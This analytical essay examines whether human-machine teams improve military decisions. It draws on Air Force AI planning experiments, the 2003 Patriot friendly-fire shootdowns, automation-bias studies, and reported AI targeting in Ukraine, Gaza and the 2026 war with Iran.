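In DASH 3, in September 2025, crews and software had to produce complete courses of action. According to the Air Force's account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, 97% of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid, while 48% of the plans people produced were valid. People took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than a minute.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the conditions made people look worse than they would in their normal jobs. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them problems outside their usual training. Most knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants worked with unclassified data instead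 of the real figures that crews knew. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it under pressure.

The software also had an advantage because the company with the best program had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its program could use them. Staff in a real crisis might not have time for this. The 97% is also the best result from several competing tools, and the Air Force did not publish the others' scores. Organisers added the effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully represent them.

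Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing an executable plan. If software did all 13, each step were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, the chance of a plan with no errors would be

0.97¹³ ≈ 67%.

At that accuracy, to do more good than harm, a reviewer of finished plans would only need to correct bad plans at about twice the rate at which she spoiled good ones. Errors may not be independent, and a later step might catch an earlier mistake. Even so, people who can add little to the software's work on one step could still add a great deal to the whole process.

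The 48% also does not show how well battle managers would review the machine's plans. Writing a plan for unfamiliar forces in 19 minutes is harder than noticing that an aircraft in a finished plan will run out of fuel. Lieutenant Nguyen, who called some of the drafts 80% solutions, was improving them rather than accepting or rejecting them. A team that starts from such drafts could do better than either partner or spend several minutes making good plans worse, and the published figures do not show which would happen.

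### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the functions from the three DASH events in a larger experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One program proposed what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. The programs came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force members took part alongside Air Force crews.

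In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could complete five or six in that time with the software. Like the seven-fold figure from DASH 1, this describes people working with software. But it is one officer's impression, his team had practiced for another week, and he gave no error rate.

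Accuracy matters more when programs depend on one another. If each of the three were as accurate as the best program in DASH 3 and their errors were independent, about 91% of the results would be error-free. If one of them were only 70% accurate, the figure would fall to about 66%. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions, as in previous events.

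ExecutiveGov reported on another DASH experiment in September 2026, in which a Space Force officer led the crew. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, but the account contains no scores. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, and towards game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose. Such problems are more like those in war, but they will be harder to score because expert judges may disagree about whether a plan was valid.

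### The missing score

None of these published results compares a team's accuracy with that of its software alone. DASH 2 ended with demonstrations that compared people working alone with people using software. Researchers collected data on both, but the accuracy figures that the Air Force released are for the software. The Air Force has therefore published good evidence that software can help battle managers decide faster, but no evidence that battle managers improve the software's plans.

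In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who works on the experiments, confidently predicted that human–machine teams will "outperform any person or machine working independently". Given the civilian experiments, this prediction is bold where the machine is much better than the person. It is more plausible for drafting plans, which resembles the creation tasks in which combinations did best.

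The Air Force could probably test her prediction with little extra work. The software already ranks its plans, so judges could score its original top-ranked plan and the plan a battle manager then chose or rewrote, without knowing which was which. Repeating the test with an older version of the software and with crews who had practised for longer would show whether better software or more practice improved the plans more.

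Ideally, an outside body would do the scoring. The figures so far come from the Air Force, which set the problems, judged the answers and hopes to field the software. The figures may still be accurate, and Air Force officers have been open about many of the weaknesses. But the Air Force has not published the number of plans behind the 97% and 48% figures, or explained how judges decided that a plan was valid.

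### When an enemy chooses the errors

In combat, as in the laboratory, the team's result depends on how many wrong answers are corrected and how many right ones are spoiled, but those numbers will change because an enemy is trying to change them. Whoever wrote a fake hotel review used in an experiment was not trying to defeat that particular program. The DASH 3 briefing included the chance that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. An enemy would hide or falsify that information, and a plan that judges marked as valid could then fail.

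Suppose software is right 97% of the time when nobody interferes with it. The enemy manages to deceive it in a fifth of cases, and in those it is right only 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy becomes

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.40 ≈ 86%.

To improve on the machine alone, the reviewer's rate of correcting errors now has to be about 6 times her rate of spoiling right answers, down from about 32 times. If she spoils 5% of right answers, she has to correct about 30% of the errors, whereas before the deception even correcting all of them would not have been enough. A reviewer who made results worse in peacetime tests could therefore improve them in war. An armed force that removed her because of the 97% figure would learn this only once it was at war.

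A human reviewer can correct the machine's mistake only if the trick that fools the machine does not also fool her. She would recognise a panda at once in a photograph altered to mislead image-recognition software, because the change affects only the software. A full-size decoy that looks like a missile launcher from the air may deceive both of them. People add most where they and the machine fail for different reasons, which is more likely if the reviewer has another source of information, such as a patrol or a radio intercept, than if she looks at the same picture.

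The enemy can also make the reviewer too suspicious. Once she knows that some targets are decoys, she may start to reject real ones. If the share of the machine's right answers that she wrongly changes rises from 5% to 15%, she has to correct 89% of its errors to be worth keeping, so suspicion alone could again make the team less accurate than the machine alone.

Some researchers have begun to test teams against an attacker. *DASH* (2025), which is unrelated to the Air Force series despite its name, describes a simulated team of ground robots, an AI agent and a human analyst in which an attacker may have taken over some of the robots. In the full version, robots check one another's reports from different angles, and the agent gives important tasks to the robots it trusts most. The agent also tests suspect robots with bait tasks before it triggers any defence. Other versions remove the bait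 tasks, both information sharing and requests for human help, or all the defences. Comparing the versions can show how much the team gains from working together and how much it gains from the defences themselves.

Researchers in a laboratory also know the correct answers. A commander may never learn whether the lorry she spared was a launcher, so she cannot measure *A*, *f* or *c* during the war. She has to rely on estimates from exercises, which will mislead her unless someone in the exercises had the job of deceiving both the software and the people reviewing it.

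## Whether people can catch the machine's mistakes in time

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Both times the system had reported an enemy missile that did not exist, and people at the controls could have stopped the attack. The case for human–machine teams depends on people catching such errors, so it matters why these crews did not.

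### The Patriot in Iraq

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station. Icons on a screen in the station show how the computers have assessed each object, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, thought the mode reasonable for Safeguard but not for Patriot, which covers lower and much busier airspace.

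Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of a British inquiry, these criteria were too broad because they covered many such missiles worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

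The battery's crew had almost no evidence that the symbol was wrong. The battery sent the aircraft an automatic radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

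They fired, as their rules allowed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence. The British board also blamed the software's criteria, the rules of engagement, and training that had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. It found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may be killed and its radar destroyed.

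After this accident, commanders wanted another check before any shot. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

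US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command said that one battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile, and the agreement made all of them more confident. In this version, the command centre deliberately ordered the launch.

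*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, suggests why the agreement was such weak evidence. Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks. A second battery of the same type is poor confirmation, because whatever misled the first can mislead it too. Some crews did wonder whether the targets on their screens were real, according to a CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database.

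The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, probably successfully each time. It also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is one error per 20,500 sorties, but because the system engaged only 11 targets, 18% of its engagements were mistakes. With half as many errors, 1 engagement in 10 would still have been a mistake. Crews could have compensated by doubting every alarm, but the Army had taught them to trust the alarms.

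### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more friendly-fire launches, but Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before the crew can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

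The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and increased oversight of decisions to fire. It began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the system's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley writes that similar errors occurred in later tests of new software when events departed from the script.

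Hawley considers a poorly trained crew little better than no crew, because the system is then fully automatic in practice. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the software. The manufacturer, Raytheon, worked from requirements fixed at the start, and operators tried the software only when it was too late to change the basic design. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. *Machine Failing* therefore doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much, since they would still have had little time or information.

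That is probably right about the F/A-18, but less so about the Tornado, because a crew trained on false alarms might have waited. Narrower software criteria could also have saved the Tornado without any change in the crew. Both remedies depended on an institution that acted on its own test results. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that no one had produced a robust fix for IFF even though it had performed badly in many exercises.

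Such accidents still happen. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, commanders saw the mistake coming, but too late to prevent it. The accident alone does not show that software misled anyone.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Hawley blames excessive trust in the automation for both Patriot accidents. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any evidence against the software's output, so their mistake is not a clear case of automation bias. Laboratory experiments can isolate the bias because the researchers control what participants see.

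In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight with accurate instruments. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, most students followed the recommendation.

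Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects automation bias. About 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a hypothetical military setting, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, described as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task, the adviser's described competence and people's general trust in AI also affected the results.

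This result should worry a force that plans to teach everyone the basics of AI, as the US Air Force does. A short course might move people from trusting software too little to trusting it too much. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not teach anyone, so it cannot show that a course would have this effect.

There is little evidence about military users. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in a similar experiment, but cadets lack years of experience at a console. The Air Force's DASH experiments used working battle managers, but the published results do not include how many of the software's errors the managers caught.

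The opposite mistake, rejecting or avoiding good automation, can also kill. *Machine Failing* describes how the commander of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* got used to running the ship's navigation system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automated functions. Backup mode removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering. In August 2017, confusion about who had control sent the ship into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died.

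People may also misread a machine that is right. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times. An engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. Another possible cause is that Aegis had reassigned the airliner's track number to a US aircraft that was landing, without alerting the crew. A clearer display could have corrected either misunderstanding without more accurate data.

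### Staying alert and keeping skills

Hawley became involved in the Patriot investigation after General Michael Vane asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" Vane described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in Iraq for 30 days. If only one unit had engaged each of the nine missiles, the average unit would have waited about 200 days for an engagement. Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to watch a screen closely for that long when nothing happens.

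A machine's success can make its mistakes harder to catch. The UK Ministry of Defence lists four sources of trust in a machine: understanding how it works, being able to predict it, seeing it work often, and the conditions in which people use it. But Hawley observes that long periods without failure also make operators complacent, so they stop making useful checks. After seeing 5,000 correct classifications, an operator has good reason to trust the next one but has had little practice at noticing errors.

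Skills fade in the same way. After 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had lost some of the skill needed to keep track of everything in the air, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The UK Ministry of Defence's textbook case is Air France flight 447, whose pilots lost control over the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disengaged. Simulators help, but Hawley warns that they cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene.

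In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) fear that commanders will gradually lose what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. They argue that officers develop this ability only by repeatedly judging for themselves, so habitual deference to software prevents it from forming. They add that staffs who use the same AI systems will have the same blind spots, as the two Patriot batteries did. They also warn that political choices can end up inside the software, where commanders neither see them nor answer for them.

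Some of their evidence is weak. They cite research finding that people accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong, but such rates depend on the task and the people. They also claim that the benefit of AI starts to decline as soon as operators accept its output without checking. That claim is too strong, because the image analyst in the earlier example does better by accepting every answer than by working alone.

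Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's concern about how officers learn is harder to dismiss. An hour-long experiment cannot detect a loss of skill that develops over a career. A colonel who has spent ten years choosing between drafts may never have planned an operation from scratch, and she might not find out whether she can until the network fails. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to write down their reasoning, academies to make officers practise challenging recommendations, and headquarters to keep a way to work without computers. These measures are cheap enough to try. An army could also check for lost skill by having its staffs plan one exercise a year unaided and comparing the results over time.

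### More options in the same ten minutes

More output from the machine can leave people less able to judge it. Suppose an officer has ten minutes to choose a course of action. To compare the options properly, she has to consider them in pairs.

| Options | Time per option | Pairs | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 s | 3 | 200 s |
| 10 | 60 s | 45 | 13 s |
| 30 | 20 s | 435 | 1.4 s |

Some checks take the same time however fast the software is. If an officer reviewing the software's options needs three minutes to ask another unit what it can see, she can make three calls in ten minutes. That lets her check something about each of three options, but only one in ten if there are 30. Faster software helps her only if her commander lets her spend the time it saves on review. If it cuts an hour's planning to a minute, she has 59 minutes to look for mistakes if he still allows an hour,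 but only one minute if he now wants the plan in two.

The UK Ministry of Defence warned of the illusion of a human decision. Even a list of 30 plans can create that illusion if the software's ranking steers an officer away from 27 of them, or if all 30 rely on the same false report. She would learn more from three plans that make different assumptions about where the enemy is.

### Tool or teammate

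Some critics think the word "team" encourages people to trust machines too much. Peter Layton takes the word almost literally in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*. He writes that people and machines in a team share their thinking, which makes such teams "truly new actors" in war. But he also warns that machines will favour whatever can be counted and may draw commanders into wars of attrition.

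The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the idea of a machine as a teammate. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022) he argues that computers are not people and cannot take responsibility, so designers should build powerful tools that leave a person in control. He thinks designers who imagine a teammate will tend to imitate human behaviour instead of giving users clear displays and ways to steer the machine. He also denies that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while the photographer still chooses the picture and the moment.

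The objection is especially serious in war because someone has to answer for each attack. If people say "the team" made a mistake, they can easily overlook the officer who approved the strike, the commander who gave her 20 seconds and the company that wrote the software. But investigators can overlook people without using the word "team". According to *Machine Failing*, the official report on the *Vincennes* refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

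Researchers can study machines as team members without believing that a machine is a colleague. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need in order to work together, including the ability to predict and redirect each other and to signal when they are in difficulty. Designers can turn each of these into a requirement. Patriot would have failed at least two of them. The tactical director did not predict that a ready launcher would fire, and Hawley complains that automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the system.

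Shneiderman would probably want the same improvements, since a good tool is also predictable and easy to redirect. The disagreement over whether a machine is a tool or a teammate matters more when the machine acts without contact with its operator, such as a drone that keeps searching after it loses its link, because nobody is controlling it then. Engineers can use the methods of team research without adopting its vocabulary. "Tool" is the safer word when a force decides who is responsible for an attack, because nobody expects a tool to share the blame.

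### Ways to reduce misplaced trust

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied accidents with cars, airliners and air defences and concluded that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. Experiments give some support for particular remedies, though most of them used civilian tasks.

One remedy is to let people train with a machine that makes mistakes. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The Army's experience with Patriot also suggests that such training has limited benefit. This remedy improves the team and leaves the algorithm unchanged. It is hard to choose how many mistakes the machine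 should make in training. If mistakes are as rare as they were in Iraq, trainees will never see one, but if they are common, trainees may learn to reject good advice.

Software can also display a confidence level with its advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches in icy conditions with an automated adviser. Pilots who saw its confidence level change during the flight stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a response that was not working. The display helps only if the confidence level is calibrated, so that advice given with 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. This remedy therefore improves both the algorithm and the team. An enemy can undermine it by altering the software's input to produce a wrong answer with almost complete confidence, as happened with the altered photograph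 of a panda.

Slowing people down makes them think before they accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people wait for the AI's advice, request it or decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but participants disliked the most effective ones most. They also slow the team down. In Iraq, a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but keeping launchers on standby contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, and requiring permission for every shot left Patriot unable to do its job. A fixed waiting time makes sense for a strike on a building, where an hour's delay may do little harm, but very little sense for an incoming missile.

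A machine can also refer uncertain cases to a person. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained medical software to decide, for each breast scan, whether to rely on an AI reading or pass the scan to a clinician. On past scans from British screening, it gave 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure without missing more cancers. Like a confidence display, this improves both the algorithm and the team, because the software has to identify doubtful cases and a person has to resolve them.

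Military systems can use simple warnings. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended changing the Tornado so that the cockpit would warn its crew of every IFF failure, and Aegis could have alerted operators whenever it reassigned a track number. But people have to notice the warnings. On the *John S. McCain*, sailors ignored them because the display was crowded and hard to interpret. The software must also be able to detect that it might be wrong. The Tornado met every one of Patriot's criteria for a missile, so only someone who knew that friendly aircraft were landing nearby could have doubted the classification.

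## What recent wars show

In the 2003 campaign in Iraq, Patriot crews had to judge a handful of alarms. In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, software has proposed or pursued thousands of targets, and officials, companies and journalists have published figures on some of the results. Many of these figures come from people with a stake in them, and they rarely separate the software's contribution from the human one.

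### Guided drones in Ukraine

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies through a video link. The link is weakest close to the target, where the drone is flying low among the enemy's jammers, so pilots often lose control in the last seconds. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot picks the target while the link still works. Software on the drone then follows the target in the video and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses control.

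Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, the average number of attempts per hit falls from about seven to fewer than two. Most of this gain comes from the algorithm, since the pilot does less when it is in use.

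Bondar's figure is an estimate, though, not the result of a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone against the same defences. Watling and Reynolds, in RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), found that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. That implies a higher baseline success rate than Bondar's, at 20–40%, although a drone can arrive and still do no damage. If theirs is the fairer baseline, guidance multiplies success by roughly two to four, rather than the four to eight that Bondar's figures suggest. They also found that the failure rate depended on the operators' skill.

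Finding a target is harder for software than following one. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it better suited to large offensives, when vehicles have to leave cover. His figure is more believable than most because his company sells drones and he has little reason to understate what they can do. The figure also fits the British ministry's argument about abrupt failure.

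Matviyuk's company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Air Force Times left the final order to strike to an operator. Three months later, another developer, Kokhanovskyy, claimed that ten drones had attacked with no link to an operator. Practice may differ between companies or may be changing.

Ukraine also uses battle-management software. A system called Delta puts reports from drones, sensors and soldiers on a shared map, and another, GIS Arta, assigns each artillery target to the guns best placed to hit it. Supporters of GIS Arta claim that it cut the time from finding a target to firing from 20 minutes to about one, but these figures don't measure how many shells hit. As with Maven, much of the time saved probably came from putting the data in one place, which does not require AI.

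### How long an advantage lasts

Hit rates in Ukraine go out of date quickly because each side keeps adapting to the other. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur shell, which steers by satellite navigation, was about 70% effective when Ukraine first fired it but only 6% effective six weeks later. The gunners and the shell had not become worse, but Russia had learned to jam the shell's navigation.

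Copying an enemy's drone technology seems to take longer than jamming it. In 2024 Russia began to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and by 2025 Ukraine was producing its own in quantity. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, with an onboard computer that could find targets on its own. Ukrainian companies had already advertised similar functions. These examples suggest a delay of several months to a year or more, but public announcements don't reliably show when a unit first had a working system.

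This supports one step in the argument for teams, that a lead in algorithms does not last long. It gives less support to the next step, that a lead in skill lasts longer, because tactics spread too. An enemy can watch how drones attack and change how it hides, or film its own attacks and use the recordings for training. If both software and tactics become outdated within months, the side that can keep producing new ones has the lasting advantage, as the institutional argument implies.

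### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In Gaza the best-known Israeli systems do not steer weapons but suggest whom and what to attack. In *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham described three of them, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers:

- The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures.
- Lavender rates people in Gaza by how closely their data resemble those of known militants. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.
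- Where's Daddy? alerts officers when a marked person enters his family's home.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The people Lavender wrongly marked included police officers, militants' relatives, and men who shared a militant's name or used his old phone.

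At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If Lavender was 90% accurate across the list, 3,700 names were wrong, although the army did not attack everyone on it. Checking that a target is male does not catch men who were listed by mistake. In terms of the earlier formula, the officer corrects almost none of Lavender's errors and overturns almost none of its correct answers, so the team is about as accurate as Lavender alone. One of Abraham's sources said he had "zero added value as a human".

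The officer was formally in the loop, but by Abraham's account the result depended on the algorithm and on the commanders who accepted a 10% error rate. The officers knew the software made mistakes, and their superiors had told them to follow it anyway, so automation bias is a poor explanation. Longer training would not have helped, because an officer had only 20 seconds.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the rules. Part of this dispute is about what to call the software, since a database can also score the people in it. How thoroughly analysts checked the targets is more important, but outsiders cannot determine that without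 records of the analysts' work.

Later investigations revealed more about the rules for strikes than about the software. The New York Times reported in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The same month, The Washington Post described in *Israel built an ‘AI factory’ for war* disagreement within the military over the quality of AI-produced intelligence and whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. Neither newspaper independently measured Lavender's error rate.

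In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that in May of that year listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then, so named fighters made up about 17% of the total. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, accurate software could have produced the same share. If a target list contained no mistakes and each strike killed the fighter and five people near him, one in six of the dead, or about 17%, would be a fighter. A better algorithm could not change that share if the rules still allowed strikes on family homes.

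Israel's target-finding became faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said that the army had once found 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 a machine produced 100 in a day. *The Human-Machine Team* argued for this kind of output and predicted a bottleneck at the approval stage. The bottleneck appeared, and if Abraham's sources are right, the army dealt with it by making approval almost automatic.

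### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons to use against them. Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites sources who said Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Air Force Times adds that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role of scanning and summarising documents.

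People gave the orders, according to the Pentagon. "AI is not making lethal decisions", Hegseth told a Senate committee.

The best-documented result is the number of strikes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reports often credit the software with all of these strikes, but they measure its output differently. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, while Air Force Times reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates. The number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were within range, and on a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades.

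Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and that they now do the work in one. As in the 18th Airborne Corps, much of that gain probably comes from joining databases rather than recognising targets.

Staff can check fixed sites in advance, so a rate of one strike every 86 seconds does not show how long they spent on each target. On the day before the war, 125 analysts working eight hours could have spent an hour checking each of 1,000 targets. The pace matters more for launchers and vehicles that forces discover during the fighting, because nobody can check those beforehand.

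### The tool that saved aircraft

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, made the clearest claim that AI improved a result in this war. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk from the first day. Top-secret intelligence about threats took 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit or ground control station, because people had to prepare a less classified version that crews could receive. A small team used AI "bots", supervised by people, to do this in two to three seconds.

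A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in the time the old method took, and about 250 metres in three seconds. A warning that arrives before the drone reaches a missile battery is worth more than one that arrives afterwards, so the mechanism is plausible.

The size of the benefit is unknown. Conley said that "we have data that indicates that we've saved a lot of aircraft", but *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) gives no number and does not explain how his command counted them. The command would have had to estimate how many aircraft Iran would have shot down without the tool, since some crews would have avoided the threat anyway and some batteries would have missed. Conley also had a reason to present his command's work favourably to the committee.

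If he is right, the software deserves part of the credit, because it did in seconds what took people half an hour. So do the nine crew members he said used the bots, and the command that let specialists change a procedure for handling secrets on the first day of a war. The case fits the argument from speed better than most because the tool removed a clerical delay. Nobody gave up a decision about whom to kill, and the pilot still chose how to respond to the warning.

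### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three missiles and at least 165 deaths, and other death tolls are somewhat higher. Most of the victims were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, the school was inside the same compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

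Whether AI had any part in the choice of this target is not established. Nor has anyone ruled it out.

Futurism, relaying The New York Times, reports preliminary findings that officers at US Central Command made the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources gave Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) similar explanations. According to the Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

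Albergotti's sources, who are former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the people who built the target list. They say the compound would have been on the list long before the war, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have requested a software comparison of new and old satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. There was also an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

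These accounts make it unlikely that an algorithm first proposed the school as a target. They don't show whether Maven ranked it, matched a missile to it or moved it through approval faster than people could check. In March, the military was investigating whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault. In July, AP News (2026) reported that the administration had not accepted blame or released its findings. The findings were still unpublished in mid-September.

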